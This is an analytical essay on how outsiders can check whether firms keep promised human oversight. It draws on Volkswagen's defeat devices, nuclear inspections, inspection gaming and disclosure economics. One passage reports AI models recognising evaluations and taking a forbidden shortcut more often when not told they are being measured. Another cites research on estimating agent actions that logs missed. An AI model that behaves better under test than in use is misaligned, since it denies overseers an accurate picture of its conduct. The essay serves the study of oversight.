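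Refused applicants already get a letter, which could serve as a receipt. If B had to print each refusal's Merkle hashes on the letter, perhaps as a QR code, an applicant could use a phone to check that the refusal was in the log whose root B had deposited. Most applicants wouldn't check, but B couldn't predict which ones would, so leaving out any refusal would risk detection.

An inspector can check a company's log against its computing capacity, much as an accountant checks its books against a bank statement. A company with 10,000 AI chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If its logged jobs and idle time add up to 228,000, a shadow system may have used the missing 12,000. The cloud company that rents out the chips could supply the total, or an inspector could estimate it from electricity use. Small errors matter because a meter that is accurate to 2% could miss 4,800 chip-hours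 a day.

This method suits AI developers, whose largest systems need a lot of computing power. It would hardly help with a lender, whose scoring program might run on a laptop. It also measures only computation, which is the same whether an officer studies the program's proposals or ignores them.

### Tracing letters back to the log

An inspector can test whether B's log is complete by collecting refusal letters and looking for each refusal in the log, as accountants trace suppliers' invoices into a company's books. Starting with the log and looking for matching letters shows only that the logged refusals took place.

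Suppose 1% of B's refusals, or four a day, are missing from the log. By the sampling formula used earlier, tracing 299 letters gives a probability of 1 − 0.99^299, or about 95%, of finding at least one of them.

B must not choose the letters, because it would hand over only those that match its log. The inspector could instead get a credit bureau's list of people whose credit records B had checked, and contact them. Some won't reply, but this does little harm to the check unless the refusals B left out of its log went mainly to people who rarely answer official letters.

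If all 299 letters match, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1% of refusals are missing from the log. That is weaker than B's promise, which covers every refusal. B refuses 24,000 people in a quarter. If one of those refusals is missing from the log, the inspector would have to trace 22,800 letters for a 95% chance of finding it.

Lender A may not need that much certainty. At 12 minutes per review, B saves only 48 minutes of work a day by not sending four refusals to its officers, which is little reason to risk a fine. A mainly wants to know whether B has saved the wages of nine officers, and a sample of a few hundred letters would easily show whether the log is missing enough refusals to account for nine officers' work.

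When every available list of refusals is incomplete, the overlap between two lists can still be used to estimate how many refusals are missing from both. Suppose B's log has 380 refusals and a bureau's list has 300, of which 285 appear in both. Then 95 are only in the log and 15 are only on the bureau's list. If the two lists miss refusals independently, the estimated number missing from both is 95 × 15 / 285, or 5. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

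Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried a version of this on AI agents after repeatedly shutting down the software that carried their logs. The estimated range included the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to just under 90%, too low to show that the method met its 90% target. The estimate also used a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run. Without that record, the range included the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

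The method is much less reliable when a firm hides decisions on purpose. If B skips the credit check for the 20 people its shadow system refuses, every name on the bureau's list will also be in the log, and the estimate of missing refusals will be zero. Theodoro found a similar problem in simulations. When records of actions that left no visible result were 20% more likely to go missing, the estimated range included the true number only 19% of the time, and the output contained no sign of the error.

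### Messages that never reached the archive

American brokers must keep their employees' business messages so that regulators can read them later. Many employees used WhatsApp or text messages on their own phones instead. The official archives may have been intact, but they left out much of what people had said.

JPMorgan's brokerage was the first large case. From January 2018 to November 2020, its employees discussed business in text messages and personal emails that the firm did not keep, according to IAPP, a privacy association. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a $125 million penalty in *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), and a penalty from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) brought the total to $200 million. In September 2022, the SEC imposed another $1.1 billion in penalties on a group of firms and the CFTC imposed $710 million,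 ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported.

The law firm Reed Smith reports that in many cases nearly everyone whose messages the SEC sampled had used unapproved channels, and that senior managers had done so too. Firms could hardly rely on those managers to enforce the rule. Investigators could still check phones, because a text message leaves a copy on both the sender's and the recipient's.

Compliance Week puts the two agencies' penalties at nearly $3.6 billion. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the SEC's share since its 2022 financial year was $2.3 billion from 95 cases, or about $24 million a case. The futures exchanges' largest fine for a mislabelled order was $10,000. A $24 million penalty would be nearly 180 times the $135,000 that B saves in a quarter by employing one officer instead of ten.

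But a regulator can change its mind about what to penalize. In a statement that Foley & Lardner, another law firm, dates to 7 April 2026, the SEC under new leadership said these cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and were a poor use of its resources. Cases about missing records rarely show direct harm, because the evidence may be in those records. If lenders expect a future regulator to take the same view of off-log refusals, the fine they expect falls even if they are just as likely to be caught.

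### Iraq's undeclared programme

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct without being complete. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later agreed to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1980s the agency's inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material where Iraq had said it was.

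After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not visited. The earlier inspectors' findings about the declared material were correct but gave false comfort.

A year later the agency used physical evidence to test North Korea's declaration that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples from the plant, an independent record that North Korea had not known how to falsify, pointed to several operations over a longer period, so the country had probably separated more plutonium than it declared.

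The IAEA then set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Under its model Additional Protocol of 1997, countries declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Countries also report their exports of specialised equipment, so the agency can compare a buyer's declaration with what the sellers reported.

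Even with these powers, the agency is slow to conclude that a country has declared everything. For 2022 it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 74 of the 134 countries that had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. It was still evaluating the other 60. For countries without the protocol, its conclusions generally cover only the material they have declared.

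### Decisions that leave no outside trace

A lender can turn away a borrower without leaving a trace, whereas enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. B could add a "check your chances" tool to its website that advises some visitors not to apply. Those who took the advice would in effect have been refused by a program, but they would submit no application, undergo no credit check and receive no letter. B's log of formal refusals would still be complete and would match every outside record.

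Decisions to do nothing are similar. If B's program decides which customers get a higher credit limit, the customers it passes over don't learn that they were considered. An inspector could ask for the full list of customers and check that each has a logged decision, but only if B has promised to make and log one for every customer.

A second record may also not be independent of the first. If B's parent company owns the mail service, or the credit bureau depends on B's fees, the two records may match because the same people arranged both. Jervis's warning about inspection also applies, because none of these records can show what B will do next year.

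Outside records are weakest at showing who made each decision, which is what matters most to lender A. Instead of leaving out the 20 refusals its program made alone, B could log them under the officer's name, and all 400 letters would match the log. If the log requires a signature from the officer's device, B can meet that requirement by having someone press a button 20 more times.

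## Can a firm pass inspections and behave differently afterwards?

An inspector who sat beside lender B's officer for a day would see whether the officer read the files. But B could put ten officers to work that day and go back to one when the inspector left. Volkswagen did something similar with millions of diesel cars, whose software turned the pollution controls fully on during official tests and weakened them on the road.

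### A test that a car could recognise

Regulators in the United States and Europe required each new car model to pass a laboratory emissions test before the carmaker could sell it. The car followed a published speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, rollers that let the driven wheels turn while the car stays in place. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the profile is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but carmakers also know exactly what it involves.

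Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the software of its engine control units and from technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. The software worked in four steps:

1. When the engine started, it checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set ranges, as they usually were on ordinary drives too, the car began in test mode.
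2. It then tracked the distance d that the car had covered by time t and compared it with several stored profiles, most of which closely followed known tests. Profile i remained possible only while lowerᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ upperᵢ(t).
3. From 2009, some profiles also required the steering wheel to stay within 20 degrees of straight ahead, since nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer.
4. Once the car had strayed from every profile, the software switched to road mode.

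The software kept the car in test mode until something ruled out a test. A car that stayed in test mode on the road polluted less, but one that switched to road mode in a laboratory could have exposed the scheme. The software therefore didn't have to recognize tests accurately, as long as nearly all its errors left cars in test mode on the road.

Cruder signals also distinguished tests from ordinary driving. In the early 1990s, General Motors made Cadillacs that changed their fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and laboratories tested cars with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X used a timer to clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect tests.

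### Why the road mode paid

Diesel engines produce soot and lung-damaging nitrogen oxides. Feeding some exhaust back into the engine reduces the nitrogen oxides but creates more soot, which clogs a filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the rules required 120,000. Some cars also trapped nitrogen oxides in a catalyst and had to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clean it.

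Road mode avoided much of this wear and fuel use. Customers would have noticed if the filter needed replacing early, but they could not see nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen could therefore offer a cheaper or more convenient car than a rival that kept its emissions controls on, much as B can undercut a lender that pays ten officers.

Switching modes also took almost no effort once the code existed. Bosch, which supplied the control units, wrote the software, and carmakers set its parameters for each model. The earliest version Contag and colleagues found with distance profiles dates from May 2007, more than eight years before the public learned of it.

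### How outsiders found it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary use. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars with portable instruments that measured the exhaust on the road. The routes represented driving in California's main cities, and one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

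*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that two Volkswagens passed when engineers tested them on the California regulator's dynamometer but exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit.

The engineers did not need Volkswagen's software or permission, and they did not depend on the company for their income. They also did not need much money. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,387.

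Their measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little to help. Regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the engineers reported their results.

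On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen had installed the software responsible in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

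EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in June 2016 and $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in January 2017. By July 2026, Volkswagen had paid over €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad. That is about €2,900 per affected vehicle.

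### Tests on the road

Within days of the notice, the EPA told carmakers that it would add checks for defeat devices, meaning equipment or software that weakens emission controls in normal use. It would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). It declined to tell carmakers in advance what the checks would involve.

The European Union introduced a compulsory road test with portable instruments for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The test initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, later reduced to 1.43 times. Roadside sensors have since measured much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under this test than from earlier models. But the test covers only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car may pollute more outside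 them.

Europe's earlier tests had failed to catch high emissions from many cars besides Volkswagen's. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Many carmakers did not deny that their emissions controls weakened on the road, but claimed a legal exemption, such as the one for protecting the engine from damage.

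American rules made it harder for a carmaker to invent a reason for such a device after the event. A carmaker applying for approval had to list every device that altered the emission controls, what it sensed and why the car needed it (ICCT, 2016). An undeclared device was a violation even if the regulator could not prove what it was for. European rules at the time differed on disclosure and penalties.

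Inspectors can also search the software. Contag and colleagues built a program that looked for stored test profiles and found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions of engine software. The program would have missed the Fiat's timer, which used no such profile. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out seven steps for finding suspicious changes by testing the vehicle, without reading its code.

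### Cheating after Volkswagen

Volkswagen's penalties did not end the practice. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes the West Virginia centre's later tests of five Jeep and Ram diesels. Their maker, Fiat Chrysler's American company, pleaded guilty in 2022 to a criminal charge over its diesels and agreed to pay about $300 million.

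In the largest later case, the engine maker Cummins agreed to a $1.675 billion civil penalty, announced in December 2023. US authorities alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices and that about 330,000 more had undeclared features. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing. Some of these trucks went on sale years after Volkswagen was exposed, so Volkswagen's penalty was evidently not enough to make every firm declare what its software did.

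Carmakers have done better in England, where about 1.6 million people have brought claims. In July 2026 the High Court rejected most of the main allegations about 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports the judge's ruling that a defeat device must have an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the controls work differently when the device senses a test. The claimants' lawyers called this much narrower than the interpretation used elsewhere in Europe.

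The ruling also applies to about 800,000 similar claims against other makers. In October the court refused permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). The claimants' lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal instead (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The carmakers have asked for more than £120 million in interim costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

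The definition would matter for lenders too. If a rule banned only reviews that B had deliberately weakened outside inspections, B could blame weaker reviews on a busy season or staff illness. Such excuses would be less useful if the rule set the same standard for every working day. Regulators could also copy the American disclosure duty and make B declare every rule that shortens a review, such as a faster procedure for small loans.

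### How a lender could prepare for an inspector

The simplest method is to hire people for the inspection. If inspectors announce a five-day visit once a year, B needs nine extra officers for those days, at a cost of $11,250. On the other 245 working days it saves $2,250 a day, or $551,250 a year.

B could also slow down during the inspection. Its one officer can review 40 refusals properly in a day, so B could leave each day's other 360 until the inspectors have gone. After five days, 1,800 applicants would be waiting for an answer. An inspector who looked only at completed files would find careful reviews and miss this backlog, but comparing application dates with decision dates would reveal it.

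A third method is to find out which cases the inspector will check. If B knows that 20 of the day's 400 refusals are in the sample, its officer can spend 12 minutes on each. That takes four hours of an eight-hour day and leaves 38 seconds for each of the other 380. The sampled files would accurately record how those 20 were reviewed, but the inspector couldn't use them to judge how the rest were.

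All three methods depend on conditions that also helped Volkswagen.

| Condition | At Volkswagen | At lender B | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is recognisable | Fixed speed profile, no steering | Announced visit, sample chosen in advance | Unannounced visits, sample drawn after the decisions |
| Switching is cheap | One software setting | Temporary staff, delayed files | Little notice, evidence from before the visit |
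| Nobody observes ordinary operation | No routine road measurements | Reviews take place inside the firm | Continuous records, comparison of inspected and ordinary days |

### Making the test unrecognisable

Inspectors can easily hide which refusals they will check. B first deposits a checkpoint of the day's log with an outsider. The inspector then draws the sample using a random number that neither side could have predicted. By then the officer has already decided the sampled files, so B cannot give them special treatment.

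Hiding the date of a visit makes it riskier to employ only one officer. Suppose inspectors make v surprise visits in a year of 250 working days and always recognise understaffing when they see it. A day of understaffing saves B $2,250 and coincides with a visit v/250 of the time on average. The fine F for each discovery must therefore satisfy

F × v/250 > 2,250, or F > 562,500/v.

The fine must exceed $562,500 with one visit a year, or $140,625 with four. Visits must remain unpredictable, because B could safely cheat for months if inspectors never returned soon after a visit.

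Unannounced inspections can also change behavior, because staff know they are being inspected once the inspector arrives. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied unannounced accreditation inspections at American hospitals. Among older patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The difference is small, and the study could not show what staff did differently, but it suggests that people may work more carefully while inspectors are present, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

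An inspector at B should therefore begin with the files from before the visit. If the inspector arrives at 11:00, B may be able to borrow nine officers from another department by noon. But it can't change how the morning's refusals were handled, and if it deposits a checkpoint of its log every hour, it can't rewrite the morning's log entries either. B could still have falsified the entries when it wrote them, so the inspector would also want to know who was in the office then.

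The program that proposes the refusals may itself behave differently in a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to specify what a test looked like, but some AI models can recognise one without being told. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model that considers this may not act on it, but in a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that a related model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt stated that the task measured its behaviour. An inspector who tests a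 lender's AI system in an obvious test may therefore see better conduct than applicants get.

### Comparing inspected and ordinary days

The hospital study was possible because hospitals record deaths every week, whether or not inspectors are present. A similar study of a lender would require it to record its reviews in the same way all year.

Suppose B's officers reverse 40 of 2,000 proposed refusals during an inspection week and 6 of 2,000 in an ordinary week. If they were equally likely to reverse a proposal in both weeks, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. An inspector would still have to rule out other causes, such as a different mix of applicants. Officers may also have taken more care because someone was watching. In that case B has not deceived anyone, but its ordinary reviews are still inadequate.

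B could reduce the gap by staging reversals all year, but staffing is harder to fake because wages are also recorded outside the firm. If B reports pay for one loan officer to the tax authority in most months and for ten in the month of an inspection, it fairly clearly added the other nine for the inspection. B could keep all ten on the payroll and give nine of them other work, but it would then lose the saving from automation unless it needed that work done.

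### Exhaust and judgement

The engineers in West Virginia could measure nitrogen oxides and compare the result with a legal limit. No instrument measures whether a loan officer understood an application, and B can stage indirect signs such as review time.

A car's behaviour is also easier to reproduce than an officer's. Every car with the same software had the same two modes, so two Volkswagens were enough to raise suspicion about hundreds of thousands. Engineers can run the same car over the same route again with one condition changed. Officers differ from each other and from day to day, and a hurried refusal may only mean that someone was tired. An officer who reviews a file a second time may also remember it.

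Finally, the university could test a Volkswagen without access to the factory, because anyone can buy the car and its pollution comes out on a public road. But a loan officer's work stays inside the lender, so an outsider can compare ordinary days with inspected ones only if the lender or a regulator lets them see the records.

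## Would firms disclose their level of human oversight voluntarily?

A lender can voluntarily show its records to outsiders. Lender A, which employs ten officers, has a good reason to do so, because Lender B may keep its own staff if it believes that A is keeping its officers. Lenders that have automated more would presumably prefer to stay silent. But in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that silence would not help such firms, because the audience would assume the worst of any firm that did not disclose.

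### How silence gives a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and is not allowed to lie, but can say nothing or be vague. A seller with seven apples would never say "at least six", because "at least seven" is also true and brings a higher price. A buyer who hears "at least six" therefore concludes that there are six, and a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. The seller does best to state the true number, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

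The same reasoning applies to five firms whose staff review 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of decisions. Each firm wants its audience's estimate of its percentage to be as high as possible, and the audience assumes that every firm that doesn't disclose its percentage is at the average for the firms that don't.

| Firms still silent | Credit for silence | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
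| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

Each time the firms with the most human oversight disclose it, the average among the silent firms falls, which gives the next firm a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unraveling. It ends when only the firm with no human oversight is silent, and everyone can infer this from its silence.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and a buyer, using a property of averages. Any firm above the silent group's average would disclose, so no silent firm can be above it. If no member of a group is above its average, all the members must be identical. The 0% firm never gains by disclosing, so the silent firms must all be 0% firms.

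The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Firms can't lie, or the audience can cheaply check what they said.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The audience knows that the firm has the figure.
- Everyone whose opinion matters to the firm ranks the possible figures in the same order.
- The audience is sceptical enough to think badly of silence.

### When disclosure costs something

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. A lender might have to pay for software to count its reviews and for lawyers to check the result. Suppose this cost equals 15 points of credit for each of the five firms. The 75% and 100% firms still disclose, since they keep 60 and 85 points, more than the 50 they would get by staying silent. The 50% firm then discloses too, because it keeps 35 points instead of getting 25. The 25% firm stays silent, because it would keep only 10 points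 by disclosing and gets 12.5 by staying silent with the 0% firm. Any cost above 12.5 points would keep it silent.

This would matter little to lender A. Both lenders promised that a person would decide every refusal, so A only needs to distinguish the 100% firm from the other four. That firm discloses unless the cost exceeds 50 points, because it can never earn more than 50 by staying silent.

Costs also affect how firms respond to each other's disclosures. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) analyses several parties who inform the same audience. Under some conditions, when the others reveal more, each party reveals less if disclosure is costly but more if concealment or falsification is costly. If lenders were informing the public about automation across their industry, expensive reporting might lead each of them to leave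 it to the others. A fine for hiding the figures would instead encourage each lender to reveal more as the others did.

### When a firm may not have the figure

Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, pointed out in 1985 that a silent firm may simply not know. Take 100 lenders, 20 at each of the five levels, and let one in five at each level have never measured its reviews. These 20 lenders have no figure to disclose, and their true average is 50%. If the 16 lenders that know their figure is 0% and the 16 that know it is 25% also stay silent, the silent group has 52 members and an average of

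(20 × 50 + 16 × 25 + 16 × 0) / 52 ≈ 27.

The 25% lenders now do better by staying silent, even though disclosure is free. Four of the 52 silent lenders have a person review every refusal, so a rival that knew only that a lender was silent would put the chance that the lender was keeping its promise at 4 in 52, or about 8%. In the stag hunt described earlier, the rival would then automate, and an honest lender would lose a cooperative partner because it had never counted its reviews.

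A firm may also not know how much human oversight its system gets, either because it expects a bad figure and chooses not to measure it, or because a supplier runs the system. Presto Automation, an American company, sold a product that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto at first used another company's technology and lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help that technology needed, but it still told investors that the product eliminated human order taking.

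A firm with many figures has a different advantage, because it can choose to report only the best ones. Milgrom's main result assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second version, the buyer can absorb only k of the salesman's N facts, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. A lender that tracked review time, override rates, staff qualifications and a dozen other things could fill a one-page report with its best three. Sceptical readers would assume that the omitted figures were no better than the worst one reported, but they wouldn't learn what those figures were.

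### When rivals can use the information

In 1990 Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton modelled an established firm that wants investors to know its market is profitable but does not want to attract a new competitor. Such a firm may stay silent because its news is bad or because good news could attract the competitor, so outsiders can't assume that silence means bad news. Depending on the circumstances, the firm discloses all, some or none of its news.

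Whether this deters a lender depends on what it wants its rival to do. In the stag hunt, A wants B to know that A has kept its officers, while a lender that has secretly automated wants to hide this from its rival. B would also hesitate to publish anything that helped A copy B's software. This concern is legitimate, so a firm with another reason for secrecy could use it as an excuse.

### What people make of silence

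*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not lie. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom predicted, receivers would have guessed 1 whenever the number was withheld, so every sender except those with a 1 would have had a reason to show it.

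Senders disclosed high numbers but withheld low ones, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence. Their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback on their guesses. Most people apply for a loan only occasionally and never learn how the lender reached its decision, so they resemble these receivers. A rival lender studies the market every day and should be harder to fool.

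Food makers faced a similar choice before American law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that all the low-fat salad dressings in his sample carried a voluntary label, but most of the fattier ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers had evidently not assumed that unlabelled dressings were among the fattiest.

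Restaurant hygiene grades are closer to a lender's case because an official inspector awards them. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to have their grades published online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) found that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, as the theory predicts. But among those with an A, the best were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt their reputation was enough. A customer who assumed that every restaurant without a published grade had done badly would therefore have avoided some of the best.

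Publishing grades may also change how firms behave, though the evidence is weaker than it once seemed. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result and found that better data did not support the fall in admissions, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had struck the area before grading began. Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient.

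According to a VoxEU column on the laboratory experiment, policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator could publish a list of all licensed lenders, with "did not report" beside those that gave no figure. Applicants would then not have to notice the missing figures themselves.

### Investors and customers want different answers

People disagree about automation, whereas nearly everyone prefers a clean kitchen. Investors may reward a lender for needing fewer staff, while applicants and regulators may punish it for the same thing. Neither 0% nor 100% human review would then be the worst figure to everyone.

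This can stop unraveling almost as soon as it starts. Imagine two firms at each of the five levels, one that mainly wants to impress investors and one that mainly wants to reassure customers. The audience cannot tell which firm is which, and assumes that a silent firm reviews 50% of its decisions. The investor-minded firms at 0 and 25% disclose, to show how much they have automated. The customer-minded firms at 75 and 100% disclose, to show how much they have not. The investor-minded firms at 75 and 100% stay silent, as do the customer-minded firms at 0 and 25%. The two 50% firms have nothing to gain either way. If they also stay silent, the silent group's average is

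(75 + 100 + 0 + 25 + 50 + 50) / 6 = 50.

The audience's assumption is correct, and no other firm has a reason to disclose its level of oversight. Six of the ten firms stay silent even though disclosure is free and no firm can lie. One of the six has people review every decision and prefers that investors not know.

A firm can also describe its human oversight differently to different audiences. B could tell investors that software makes its lending decisions and tell applicants that a loan officer approves every refusal. Both statements are arguably true, because the software proposes each decision and B's officer approves it after 72 seconds.

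### People presented as software

The best-documented false claims about automation exaggerate it. The shopping app Nate promised to complete purchases on any website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this without human intervention, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) reports that he raised over $42 million.

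Prosecutors say that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, but that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the data was a trade secret. Investors could use the app themselves, but that may not have helped, because the app, like Volkswagen's cars, allegedly performed differently when someone was testing it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleged that Saniger had engineers stand by to complete test purchases during demonstrations.

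Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (June 2026), an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the case as the first about AI disclosure to head for trial instead of settling, so no court has yet tested how far the law on such claims reaches.

Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and its case shows how a company can understate human involvement by defining intervention narrowly. The company reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out the workers in the Philippines and India who typed in the orders. The first version of Presto's own technology needed a person to enter every order. A more advanced version, which it began to test in June 2023, still needed one about 70% of the time. Presto's executives had discussed which terms to use with customers, and one objected that "AI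 is doing NONE of the work" while investors were hearing about 95% accuracy.

A lender could overstate its human oversight by reporting that a person took part in every loan refusal, counting the engineer who set the program's threshold or the clerk who mailed the letters.

US securities law offers little protection against that kind of exaggeration, because it exists to protect investors. Applicants would suffer if B overstated its officers' role, but B's shareholders might profit from the wages it saved. Even in cases about misleading investors, some penalties have been modest. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively to settle charges that they had advertised AI capabilities they did not have, again without admitting or denying the charges. B would save $225,000 in 100 working days by employing one officer instead of ten.

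Enforcement may also lead honest firms to disclose less. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics. A cautious lawyer might conclude that "we value human judgement" is safer to publish than "our officers spend 12 minutes on each refusal", although rivals would learn something only from the second.

### When a rule would add something

Grossman distinguished laws that forbid sellers to lie from laws that require them to disclose. In his model, a ban on lying is enough, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. A duty to disclose becomes useful when his assumptions fail, and what it should require depends on which assumption has failed.

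If cost is all that stops firms from disclosing, requiring disclosure may achieve little. In the example with a cost of 15 points, three of the five firms disclose voluntarily and pay 45 points between them. Forcing all five to disclose would cost another 30 points and reveal only which of the other two firms reviews 25% of its decisions and which reviews none. A regulator might want to know that, but a rival that cares only whether a firm reviews everything would learn nothing useful.

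A duty to disclose adds much more when firms don't know their own figures or have audiences with opposite preferences. The regulator would have to require firms to measure their reviews, because otherwise they could truthfully report that they had no data. It would also have to make them publish a single figure, so that investors and applicants see the same one. A standard form would prevent firms from choosing their best three measures or redefining "intervention" as Presto did.

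This argument fails if nobody can check the figure. If no one can disprove a claim of 100%, even the 0% firm can safely make it. All five firms then claim 100%, and the audience credits each with the average of 50%, just as if they had all said nothing. The best firm can't separate itself from the others, so unraveling never begins. A duty to disclose would only produce five identical statements. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Patients can't verify this because "best" is too vague, and "meaningful human oversight" is too vague in the same way.

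Grossman suggested that when a quality is hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty against something easier to observe, as when a carmaker promises to repair breakdowns. A lender could promise to compensate anyone whose refusal an independent reviewer found to be wrong. If B's officer lets through eight wrong refusals a day and a quarter of those applicants claim, paying $1,125 each would cost B $2,250 a day, the full amount it saves on wages. But a lender with very accurate software and no loan officers could afford the same warranty, so the warranty would be hardly any evidence that people had made the decisions, even though it would be good evidence that the decisions were sound.

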